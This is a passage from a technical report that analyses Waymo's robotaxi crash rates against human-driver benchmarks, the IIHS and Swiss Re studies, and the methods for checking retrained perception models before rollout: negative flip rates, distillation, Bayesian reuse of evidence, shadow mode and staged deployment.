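|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
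| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo reports a 94.82% reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, or 55 fewer crashes. Human drivers would therefore be expected to have had 55 / 0.9482, or 58, so Waymo's fleet had 3. The published rate of 0.01 per million miles is too rounded to establish this, since it would fit 2, 3 or 4 crashes. The percentages for individual cities confirm the total, with two crashes in the San Francisco area and one in Phoenix.

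Three crashes is a small count, so chance could have affected it considerably. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.62 to 8.8. If the fleet's true average over this distance were 8.8 crashes, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or fewer, and if it were 0.62, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more. Dividing both limits by 58 gives a rate between 1% and 15% of the human one, which is a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

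Rounding in the published figures barely changes this interval, but a fourth crash would lower the estimate from 95% to 93%. One could still be added to the count, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

The previous edition, in Waymo (2026), covered more than 220 million miles to March and reported 94% fewer crashes than expected of human drivers, or 47 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes rather than 50. Between the two editions, the fleet therefore drove about 50 million more miles without another such crash. Human drivers would have averaged about eight over that distance.

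### Too few miles to judge deaths

Two of the three serious crashes were probably fatal. In January 2025 a human driver in a Tesla caused a crash in San Francisco that killed a 27-year-old man and involved an empty Waymo, according to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026). Later that year a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo. A third fatal crash, which killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026, happened after the period and outside the five areas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the fatal crashes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

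Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 4,895 vehicles with human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, we would expect about 6 vehicles in fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

The fleet's two fatal crashes are two-thirds fewer than the six expected of human drivers, but the difference could be due to chance. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of 2 runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which includes 6. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time.

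The large reduction in serious injuries gives some reason to expect fewer deaths, but does not prove there will be fewer, because rare failures at high speed could cause deaths while adding little to the number of serious injuries.

### The IIHS study

Teoh and his co-authors at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Waymo raises the human crash count to include unreported crashes. Teoh and his co-authors instead removed the fleet crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

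The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that were off public roads, involved no real crash or happened under manual driving, which left 736. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. A crash with an airbag deployment always counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene did not. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed disagreements.

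A total of 159 crashes were judged reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Their injury crash rate was 81% lower.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
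|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 | 3% higher |

IIHS's press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4% for Austin. Neither figure means much, because Waymo had only two crashes there and its true rate could be anything from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate. In San Francisco, the interval runs from 4% to 58% below the human rate, so the improvement was only just distinguishable from chance.

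The overall human rate of 4.06 weights each city by how much people drive there. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only a tenth of Waymo's. Weighting the cities by Waymo's miles instead gives a reduction of 67%, so the choice of weights hardly affects the result.

The researchers' judgement of what people would report could matter more. They rejected another 308 incidents involving driverless Waymos as too minor. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if more than 40% of those were reportable. The incident files mention police involvement in 16% of all the incidents the researchers rejected. If the share were the same for Waymo's rejected incidents, and all those with police involvement were counted, Waymo's rate would still be about 44% lower than the human rate.

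The study's judgements are independent, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. Teoh and Kidd have also written guidance with Waymo's researchers on making such comparisons. The study had not yet passed peer review when IIHS published it as a preprint in July 2026.

### Insurance claims and types of crash

Waymo's own method has passed peer review, though reviewers do not normally recount the crashes or the miles. Kusano and colleagues used the method in a 2025 paper that covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. According to Jang's summary, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. The June 2026 data show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type against 404 expected. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 against 169 expected, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury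 crashes.

Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on what people tell the police. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against the fleet with those against human drivers from the same postcodes. Over the first 3.8 million miles, property-damage claims were 76% lower and there were no injury claims. A second study covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that study's totals as nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, which were 88% and 92% below the human benchmark.

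Two injury claims against an expected 25 give an interval of 71% to 99% for the reduction, so there is clearly an improvement, but its size is uncertain. Liability claims reflect fault better than a count of all crashes, since people usually claim against the driver they blame. However, claims may arrive long after a crash, and a company can settle some complaints without a formal claim.

Jang's study of crash types doesn't need mileage data, so it can include every US operator. It compares each type's share of driverless vehicles' crashes with its share in a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. Two types made up a smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. The share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, and 0.19 to 0.56 times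 as large for single-vehicle crashes.

In rear-end crashes, human drivers strike another vehicle about as often as another vehicle strikes them. The automated vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them. Without Waymo, the ratio was about one to seven, but the interval was very wide.

These shares don't measure how often the fleet crashes, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same shares. The language model's coding of crash types also matched NHTSA's structured data only 74% of the time, although its errors make the low share of single-vehicle crashes look higher than it is. Still, the low share of turning and single-vehicle crashes fits the large reductions that Waymo reports for those kinds of crash.

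### Objections to the comparison

Waymo counts its own miles, writes its own crash reports and chose its own benchmark. It publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation, but they still have to trust the mileage. For overstated mileage to explain the entire 82% reduction in injury crashes, Waymo would have to report more than five times the miles it drove. That would be hard to hide, because California's regulator also collects mileage from robotaxi companies.

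Removing the correction for unreported crashes from Waymo's human benchmark makes its injury rates comparable with those in the IIHS study, although the two cover different years.

| City | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected (per million miles) | IIHS (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles nearly match. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate for human drivers is 3.6 times the IIHS rate, probably because Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's weighting matches its driving better, but it has a large effect on the result. With the IIHS rate and the same correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco would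 be 64% instead of 90%. If the expected number of serious crashes there were also divided by 3.6, the expected total for all five areas would fall from 58 to about 35, and Waymo's three would still be 91% fewer.

Critics also argue that Waymo's cars drive on slower streets. In the IIHS data, 48% of the Waymo cars' crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Adjusting for location does not fully correct for this difference, because a robotaxi may take a side street where most drivers would take the main road. Suppose human drivers have 0.3 serious crashes per million miles on main roads and 0.1 on side streets, and do 80% of their driving on main roads. Their average is 0.26. If the fleet splits its miles equally between the two, the fair benchmark is 0.20. A correction of that size would lower the expected number of crashes from 58 to about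 45 and the reduction from 95% to 93%.

Freeways are a more serious gap. Waymo has limited freeway mileage and leaves it out of the comparison, but 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas IIHS studied were on interstates and freeways. Waymo's safety figures therefore do not conflict with the California DMV's decision to ban its cars from freeways in November 2026, and Waymo cannot use them to argue that the ban is unnecessary.

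An average that includes drunk and distracted drivers is a low standard, but Waymo's advantage in serious crashes would remain large against a higher one. If sober, attentive drivers had half the benchmark rate, they would average 29 serious crashes over the same distance. Waymo's three would be 90% fewer, with an interval of 70% to 98%. Limiting the comparison to newer cars makes even less difference. In the second Swiss Re study, the reduction in injury claims fell from 92% to 90% when Waymo was compared only with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

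Waymo's empty cars also lower its injury rate. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Jang calculates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures somebody. Empty cars cannot explain Waymo's whole advantage, because its rates of airbag crashes and injury crashes are both 82% lower than those of human drivers, and airbag crashes do not depend on occupancy.

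Empty miles also reduce the safety benefit for riders who would otherwise have driven themselves. If half the miles are empty, carrying a passenger one mile takes two miles of driving, so 82% fewer injury crashes per mile driven becomes about 64% fewer per passenger mile. The benefit shrinks less for riders who would have taken a human-driven taxi, since taxis also drive empty between fares.

None of these adjustments covers dangerous or disruptive behaviour without a collision. A Waymo that passes a stopped school bus, enters a closed lane or blocks a fire engine does not affect the crash rate unless there is a collision. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), a repost of an article from The Verge, describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays can harm patients who were never near the car.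 Measuring non-crash incidents requires records from police, schools and emergency services, and most types of incident have no benchmark for human drivers.

### Companies that publish less

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for this kind of comparison. US operators must report their crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far they drive. IIHS found ten crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, that were reportable or possibly reportable. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Zoox had driven closer to 1 million miles, which would make its crash rate more than twice the human rate, or 10 million, which would make it a quarter of the human rate.

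Crash counts that don't account for miles driven can also make a growing fleet look more dangerous. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, mostly because it had many more cars there. NHTSA also raised the threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025, so the two counts do not cover quite the same range of crashes.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used California's mileage data to compare operators in San Francisco and found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's. Each company had driven only about a million miles or less, but the difference is still a reason not to apply Waymo's results to driverless cars in general.

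Tesla's best-known figures are for its supervised (Level 2) "Full Self-Driving" feature. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports about 1.5 million miles per minor collision with the feature, against 0.23 million for the benchmark. Because a human supervises the feature, this ratio of more than six reflects the driver as well as the software. The paper also notes that the benchmark average includes many older cars without modern safety equipment, and suggests comparing the feature with manually driven Teslas. Even then, the miles driven with the feature may be easier than those driven manually, because drivers choose when to turn it on.

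These figures are of little use for judging Tesla's robotaxis, for which the company has not published comparable mileage. In October 2026 Tesla was still limiting their hours in Austin. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company had just moved the end of service from 10 pm to 11 pm, and Elon Musk said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night. Restricting the hours reduces the risk from this perception problem.

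Baidu runs a large robotaxi service in China, where NHTSA's reporting rules do not apply. A fair comparison with human drivers would need Baidu's crashes and miles by city, along with Chinese data on the same kinds of crash among human drivers. A company's total rides or miles are not a substitute for these data.

### Why the crash rate does not measure perception

Good perception is only one possible cause of a low crash rate. Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit and avoid the crashes that people cause by drinking or looking at a phone, so they could crash less than people do even if their perception were worse than human eyesight in some conditions. Other road users also start most of the crashes that Waymo's cars do have. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 driverless crashes.

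As a result, perception could get considerably worse without much effect on the total number of crashes. Suppose missed or misclassified objects cause 10% of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, or about 18. A fault that doubled that number would have raised the total to about 201 and lowered the reduction from 82% to 80%. A count of 183 typically varies by about 14 through chance alone, so nobody could be confident that the increase reflected a real change.

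Injury crashes with pedestrians are more closely related to perception, and the fleet's 7 against a human benchmark of 93 is encouraging. But this count includes pedestrians who run into the side of a car that has detected them, and it omits pedestrians who stepped clear of a car that had not. The IIHS sample, with one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, is too small to add much. Its estimated crash rate for cyclists is 19% above the human rate, but the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate.

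Investigators need a vehicle's logs to find out what role perception played in a crash. The NTSB, for example, is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries. The crash statistics record one injured pedestrian, but not whether the car detected the child late, predicted the child's movement wrongly or approached too fast for a street near a school. Developers can use the same logs to count missed pedestrians per encounter, as in the tests before release, which would reveal a decline in perception much sooner than the crash rate would.

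### Whether one city's record applies to the next

Waymo's injury crash rate varies less between cities than the human rate does. The human benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas. A company could therefore make a reasonable first guess at Waymo's rate in a similar city, but the percentage improvement would depend largely on the human rate there.

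Counts that include minor crashes transfer less well. Jang's insurance-pricing study covers 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

The three cities other than Phoenix had 514 crashes in 69.4 million miles, or 7.4 per million. At that rate, Phoenix would have had 345 crashes, but it had 134. Predicting Austin's crashes from the other cities in the same way gives about 38, but it had 74. Jang had to estimate each city's miles from Waymo's totals. The estimates may understate the recent growth in Austin and so overstate its crash rate, but the difference between Phoenix and San Francisco is harder to explain this way.

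Jang also tried to predict crash rates for new cities by measuring how closely their streets, population and crash history resemble those of cities where Waymo already operates. The estimate for Boston, based mainly on San Francisco, is 1.2 crashes per million miles, with an interval from 0.14 to 8.3. For Miami, the interval runs from 0.05 to 11.3. The central estimates for both cities, and for Denver, are well below the rate in any of the four cities in the data, probably because the model averages over software versions that have driven very little. The wide intervals are more believable than the central estimates. Four cities were too few to show whether the similarity measure predicts better than treating every city alike, and Jang estimates that about twelve would be needed.

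Such a model may leave out the similarities that matter for perception. Two cities can have the same density of junctions but mark closed lanes differently. Waymo notes that none of its five areas has much snow, so 271 million miles there provide almost no evidence of how well a detector works when snow covers the lane markings and sticks to the sensors. The total also leaves out Waymo's newest cities. Waymo (2025) explains of an earlier edition that the comparison omits places where the fleet has driven too few miles. The software also has the least local experience in those places.

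A fleet soon drives enough miles in a new city to compare its rate of common crashes with that of human drivers there, but serious crashes take much longer. Human drivers in Atlanta have 6.44 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet would need to drive just under half a million miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. For serious-injury crashes, which human drivers have at a rate of 0.22 per million miles, it would need about 14 million. Waymo's page lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but the fleet had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would average 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time.

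## Checking a retrained model before it replaces the old one

Waymo's cars drove their 271 million miles on many software releases, so part of their record comes from perception models they no longer use. When engineers retrain a model to fix a fault, they have to check that the fault has gone and that no worse one has appeared. Checking for new faults is much harder, because they can appear in any scene that the old model handled correctly.

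### Why a fix can spread

In ordinary software, an engineer can correct the line that makes a brake light come on late, but a neural network uses the same parameters to recognise every kind of object. Suppose a simple detector scores each object as 2 × uprightness + 1 × leg movement, and reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 2.5. A person pushing a bicycle, with 0.6 for uprightness and 0.8 for leg movement, scores 2.0, so the detector misses them.

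Training raises the first weight from 2 to 3. The person now scores 2.6, so the detector finds them. But a roadside post with an uprightness of 0.9 and no leg movement rises from a score of 1.8 to 2.7, so the detector reports it as a pedestrian. In a large network, nobody can work out by hand which other outputs a change will alter. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* calls this "changing anything changes everything" and notes that adding or removing a single input can also shift the weights of all the other inputs.

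*Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) describes how a small improvement in one model can make the system that uses it worse. Wu, Guo and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fixes That Fail* (2021) with street recordings from a stereo camera. One network estimated depth from the two images, and separate networks used the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers reduced the depth network's average error from 1.28 to 1.21, then retrained the detectors on the better estimates. Average precision still fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for cars and from 34.42 to 27.64 for one of two pedestrian detectors.

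The new depth network was better at short range and worse at long range, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, so the better short-range depth should have helped. Wu and colleagues suggest that noisier data on distant pedestrians made it harder for the detector to learn what a person looks like. When they left those pedestrians out of the training data, the new depth network raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20. A team that tested only the depth network would have approved the change, so the whole chain has to go through the tests again.

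### Counting fixes and new errors

Suppose engineers run an old and a new detector on 1 million labelled pictures, each containing one road user. The old detector misses 10,000 and the new one misses 8,000.

| | New model detects | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model detects | 987,000 | 3,000 |
| Old model misses | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The totals show 20% fewer misses. The table shows that the new model fixed 5,000 old misses and introduced 3,000 new ones. These 3,000 are regressions, or negative flips, and the negative flip rate is their share of all cases:

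negative flip rate = cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong / all cases

The negative flip rate here is 0.3%. If the two models' errors were unrelated, we would expect 7,920 negative flips (1,000,000 × 99% × 0.8%). The actual number is 38% of that, a ratio called the relative negative flip rate. This ratio can be used to compare models with very different accuracy.

Neither rate measures how dangerous the errors are. If 50 of the 5,000 fixed misses and 300 of the 3,000 new ones involve people close to the car's path, the new model misses 250 more people the car could hit. Engineers therefore need to examine the flips as well as count them.

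Flips are common even when nothing important has changed. In the Amazon study *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues trained the same network twice on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, but on 6.44% of the test pictures the first model was right and the second was wrong. Estimates of the model's uncertainty did not clearly separate these pictures from the rest, so checking only the pictures with the most uncertain predictions would miss some of them.

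### Training for fewer flips

Positive-congruent training is any method that tries to reduce errors and negative flips together. Yan and colleagues based theirs on distillation, in which engineers train one network to reproduce another's outputs. Their version, focal distillation, adds a penalty for each training picture:

penalty = weight × distance between the new and old models' scores

The weight is 6 if the old model classified the picture correctly and 1 if it did not. Training therefore pushes the new model strongly to keep the old one's correct answers and less strongly to keep its mistakes. Giving the mistakes some weight was useful. With a weight of 2 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones, 2.75% of pictures flipped, compared with 5.25% when the weights were 1 and 0. Weighting the correct answers too heavily, at 21 to 1, raised the flip rate to 6.94% and the error rate to 33.55%.

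Another approach is to average several networks trained from different random starting points. This cancels some of the chance variation between them, but running them all in a car takes a lot of computing. In *ELODI*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained one network to match the average of eight, so only that one has to run after release.

| Update on ImageNet | Method | New model's error rate | Negative flip rate |
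|---|---|---|---|
| Same network trained again (Yan and colleagues) | None | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| | Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| | Average of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |
| Larger network (Yan and colleagues) | None | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| | Focal distillation | 26.53% | 2.92% |
| Larger network (Zhao and colleagues) | None | 24.66% | 4.30% |
| | ELODI | 23.10% | 2.11% |

With the larger network, focal distillation lowered the new model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points, about a sixth of what the upgrade would otherwise have gained. ELODI did not lower the new model's accuracy, but the developer has to train eight extra networks for each release. ELODI also works best if the old model was trained in the same way. An advantage for a fleet with frequent updates is that flips stayed at roughly 2% between any two of three successive models, although none was trained to copy another.

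A developer can also keep the old model and choose between the two outputs case by case, an approach mentioned in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). In the example of 1 million pictures, a car that reacts when either model detects someone would miss only the 5,000 people both models miss. It would also react to either model's false detections and need the computing power to run both.

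These experiments used photographs of single objects, so the percentages do not carry over to a car's detector, which has several pictures of each pedestrian. The experiments do show that current methods reduce flips by half or two-thirds but do not eliminate them, so a developer that uses such a method still has to test for regressions.

### Forgetting after training on new data

If engineers continue training a model on new pictures alone, its parameters shift to suit those pictures and its performance on older ones can drop sharply. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a fleet expands to a snowy city and its engineers fine-tune the detector on 100,000 snow scenes. Nothing in that training penalises the model for getting worse at detecting objects in Phoenix glare. Engineers usually mix old pictures with the new ones to prevent this, but doing so only protects performance in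 the conditions that the old pictures cover.

Keeping all the old training data does not prevent regressions. Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training pictures in each class, which lowered the error rate from 28.58% to 23.65%, but 3.98% of the test pictures went from correctly to incorrectly classified. They also found such regressions when they started training from the old model's weights.

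Adding a class, such as splitting electric-scooter riders from pedestrians, is riskier. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) explains the risk in terms of the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If a pedestrian scores 6 for "pedestrian" and 3 for "cyclist", the next-highest class, the margin is 3. If a new "scooter rider" class scores 5.5, the margin falls to 0.5, and a slight change in the image can then change the model's answer.

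In one ImageNet test, adding classes raised the error rate on the original classes from 25.55% to 28.40%. This rise of 2.85 points was the net result of larger changes, as 9.15% of the pictures went from right to wrong and 6.30% from wrong to right.

Ricci and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a fixed amount to the new classes' scores during training only. If the amount is 2, the scooter score of 5.5 counts as 7.5, so training keeps raising the pedestrian score until it exceeds the scooter score by a wider margin. They also distil from both the old model and a separately trained new one, because the added amount would otherwise leave the new classes poorly learned. One version of the method cut the flip rate to 6.09% and the error rate on the original classes to 24.68%, which was slightly lower than before the update. Another version flipped slightly fewer pictures, 6.02%, but raised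 the error rate across all classes from 32.88% to 34.12%. In the developer's case, that version would have made pedestrian recognition more stable partly by making scooter-rider recognition worse.

### What the old version's miles are worth

Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week, about half Waymo's pace in spring 2026, and receives a new release every 11 weeks. The fleet then drives 22 million miles on each release. At Waymo's benchmark crash rate, human drivers would have about 4.7 serious-injury crashes over that distance. At the 2013 US death rate, the expected number of deaths would be about 0.24.

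On the strictest view, evidence of reliability must be collected again for each release. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the evidence for a reliability claim to come from the software version the claim is about. It considers data from earlier versions unlikely to be usable for learned components, because nobody can explain what has changed inside those components.

Restarting is more practical for serious injuries than for deaths. Driving about 14 million miles, or seven weeks, without a crash that causes a serious injury would show with 95% confidence that the release is safer than human drivers. One such crash in the full 11 weeks would leave the confidence just below 95%. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles, or more than two and a half years.

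Even a good driving record is weak evidence of whether a release is worse than the one before it. At Waymo's recorded rate of serious-injury crashes, a release would have a 78% chance of driving 22 million miles without one. If a new fault doubled that rate, the chance would still be 61%.

Others count the old version's miles in full, provided that the new version is no worse. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) point to the "proven-in-use" arguments in ISO 26262 and similar principles in rail transport and US medical-device regulation. They object that in practice assessors tend to reuse all the evidence or none of it.

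A related method fits a trend to failures across successive versions. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, using 51 months of Waymo disengagements (occasions when a human took over from the software). *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, by many of the same researchers, recommends such trends for planning but argues against basing safety decisions on them. A trend may not hold after a bad release, and fewer takeovers do not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

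### Carrying over part of the evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor carry over some of the old evidence. The assessor states a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with them. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor starts 90% confident that the old version has a hundredth of the human death rate. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

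Engineers then replace the old model with a new version, which the assessor is 99% confident is no worse. In the least favourable case, there are three possibilities.

| Possibility | Probability before any driving | Miles that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions have a hundredth of the human death rate | 89% | Almost none |
| Both versions are only as safe as human drivers | 10% | Old and new |
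| The old version is nearly perfect and the new one is only as safe as human drivers | 1% | New only |

The old version's record makes it much less likely that both versions are mediocre, but only miles driven by the new version can rule out that the update made a good system worse. The new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death to restore 95% confidence. It needs none if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is only 80% confident of that, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor has stated no separate reason to trust it.

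A longer record for the old version can even raise the requirement. As the old version drives more miles without a death, the most likely explanation becomes that it was exceptionally good, so the new version could more easily be worse.

The same calculation works for serious injuries in the 11-week example. Suppose the assessor was 90% confident that the old release had a tenth of the human rate, and the old release then drove 22 million miles without a serious-injury crash. The miles the new release must drive to reach 95% confidence depend on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. It needs no further miles if the assessor is 99% confident, about 3 million (a week and a half) at 95%, and about 11 million (nearly six weeks) at 80%. For deaths, the new release still needs about 98 million miles even if the assessor is 95% confident that it is no worse, assuming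 the same beliefs about the death rate as in the published example.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the method to unchanged software in new conditions, such as the same city in summer after a winter of driving. If they were 90% confident that summer was no harder, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones. They left software updates to future work. The calculation also assumes that successive miles are independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that doubt about this assumption eventually undermines confidence in the software's reliability, even if the fleet never has a failure.

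The assessor therefore needs to justify the belief that the new release is no worse than the old one. The company's past releases give a starting point. If one in 20 turned out worse than its predecessor, 95% confidence that the new one is no worse is reasonable before any tests. The checks before release then have to support a higher figure.

### Analysing the change and testing by condition

Engineers first list what has changed, including the training data, labelling rules, network structure and any component that uses the model's output. They then work out which claims in the safety case the changes affect. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) gives the example of replacing a detector that draws boxes around objects with a network that labels every pixel. The new network can make different kinds of error, so engineers have to rework the safety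 argument.

This analysis helps them decide what to test more thoroughly, but they cannot use it to decide which tests to skip, because retraining on pictures of cones may also change how the model handles cyclists. The list may also omit a component whose developers started using the model's output without telling anyone.

Next, engineers run a regression suite, a fixed collection of cases that includes past failures and is divided by condition. Running both models on the same cases makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that among 2,000 cyclists on rainy nights, the old model misses 40 and the new one misses 60. The new model misses 30 that the old one detected, and detects 10 that the old one missed. Only these 40 cases matter, because the models perform the same on the rest. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this bad would occur about once in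 1,000 tests, so the new model is almost certainly worse at detecting these cyclists.

A suite with many conditions will raise false alarms. With 100 conditions and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, engineers should expect about five even if the new model is no worse in any of them. They can retest the flagged conditions on fresh cases. Retraining until the model passes would risk fitting it to the suite.

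Regression suites don't test conditions that nobody has included. They also often fail to detect very rare errors. If the permitted miss rate is 1 in 100,000 encounters, a suite of 10,000 encounters would probably show no misses even if the new model's rate were five times the limit.

### Replaying drives and running the model silently

In replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data from whole drives through the new software. This shows how detections change over time, which tests on single images cannot do. For example, replay can reveal a break in a pedestrian's track when the new model loses the pedestrian for half a second or assigns them a different class in every other frame.

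Replay can also reduce the labelling needed. In the example of 1 million pictures, the two models disagree on 8,000, and reviewers can find all 3,000 new misses by checking only those 8,000. They won't find the 5,000 people whom both models miss, so replay can show that a model has become worse but not that it was good enough to begin with.

Replay is less useful for testing driving decisions because the recording no longer applies once the new software would have driven differently. Tests of end-to-end models have the same problem. Recordings also cover only the places and times where the old release drove, so they leave out roads outside its operating limits.

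The next step is to run the new model on cars in shadow mode, where it receives live sensor data while the car still drives using the old model. This tests the new model in current conditions, such as this week's roadworks, and exposes faults that appear only on the car's own computer, such as a network that runs too slowly when the computer gets hot.

Silent running collects encounters quickly, but not quickly enough to verify a strict limit from scratch. At one critical encounter per 100 miles, the whole fleet in the example would record 20,000 a week. Verifying a miss-rate limit of 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 encounters, which would take 15 weeks to collect, and the next release would be due by then.

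The silent model never controls the car, so this step also misses faults that come from its effect on traffic. For example, a new release might brake for every plastic bag. The logs would show the unnecessary detections, but not whether the driver behind would have stopped in time.

### Staged rollout

Such effects appear only when the new release drives, so developers first install it in a small part of the fleet. If they choose these cars at random and keep the rest on the old release, weather and roadworks affect both groups alike.

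Crashes are too rare to guide the first stage. At Waymo's rate, 1% of the example fleet would have about one injury crash every 74 weeks. Developers can instead track more frequent events, such as hard braking, entries into closed lanes or requests for remote help. Suppose cars on the old release brake hard 20 times in 20,000 miles, the distance that 1% of the fleet covers in a week. The developer decides in advance to halt the rollout if cars on the new release brake hard 31 times over the same distance. This rule would stop the rollout about 1.4% of the time if the true rate of hard braking were unchanged, and about 94% of the time if it had doubled.

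A count of hard braking does not capture missed pedestrians, because a car does not brake for someone it fails to detect. A model that misses more people could therefore appear to drive more smoothly. The stopping rules should also include single events, such as any near miss in which replay shows that the old model would have detected the person earlier.

Rare faults can pass through the first stages unnoticed. The table assumes a fault that appears once per million miles.

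| Stage | Miles | Chance that the fault appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the fleet for one week | 20,000 | 2% |
| 10% of the fleet for two weeks | 400,000 | 33% |
| Whole fleet for one week | 2 million | 86% |

Releasing a model to a small part of the fleet first still limits the harm if the model is very bad. A model that caused serious-injury crashes at ten times the human rate would average about four a week across the whole fleet, but 0.04 a week on 1% of it.

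*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a method that links the stages of a rollout to conservative Bayesian estimates. The assessor calculates a lower limit on the chance that the fleet will complete a given further distance without a failure. The developer keeps that distance short at first, and each period of safe driving supports a longer one. This gives a reason for the size of each stage, but the early stages still depend mainly on what the assessor believed before the rollout.

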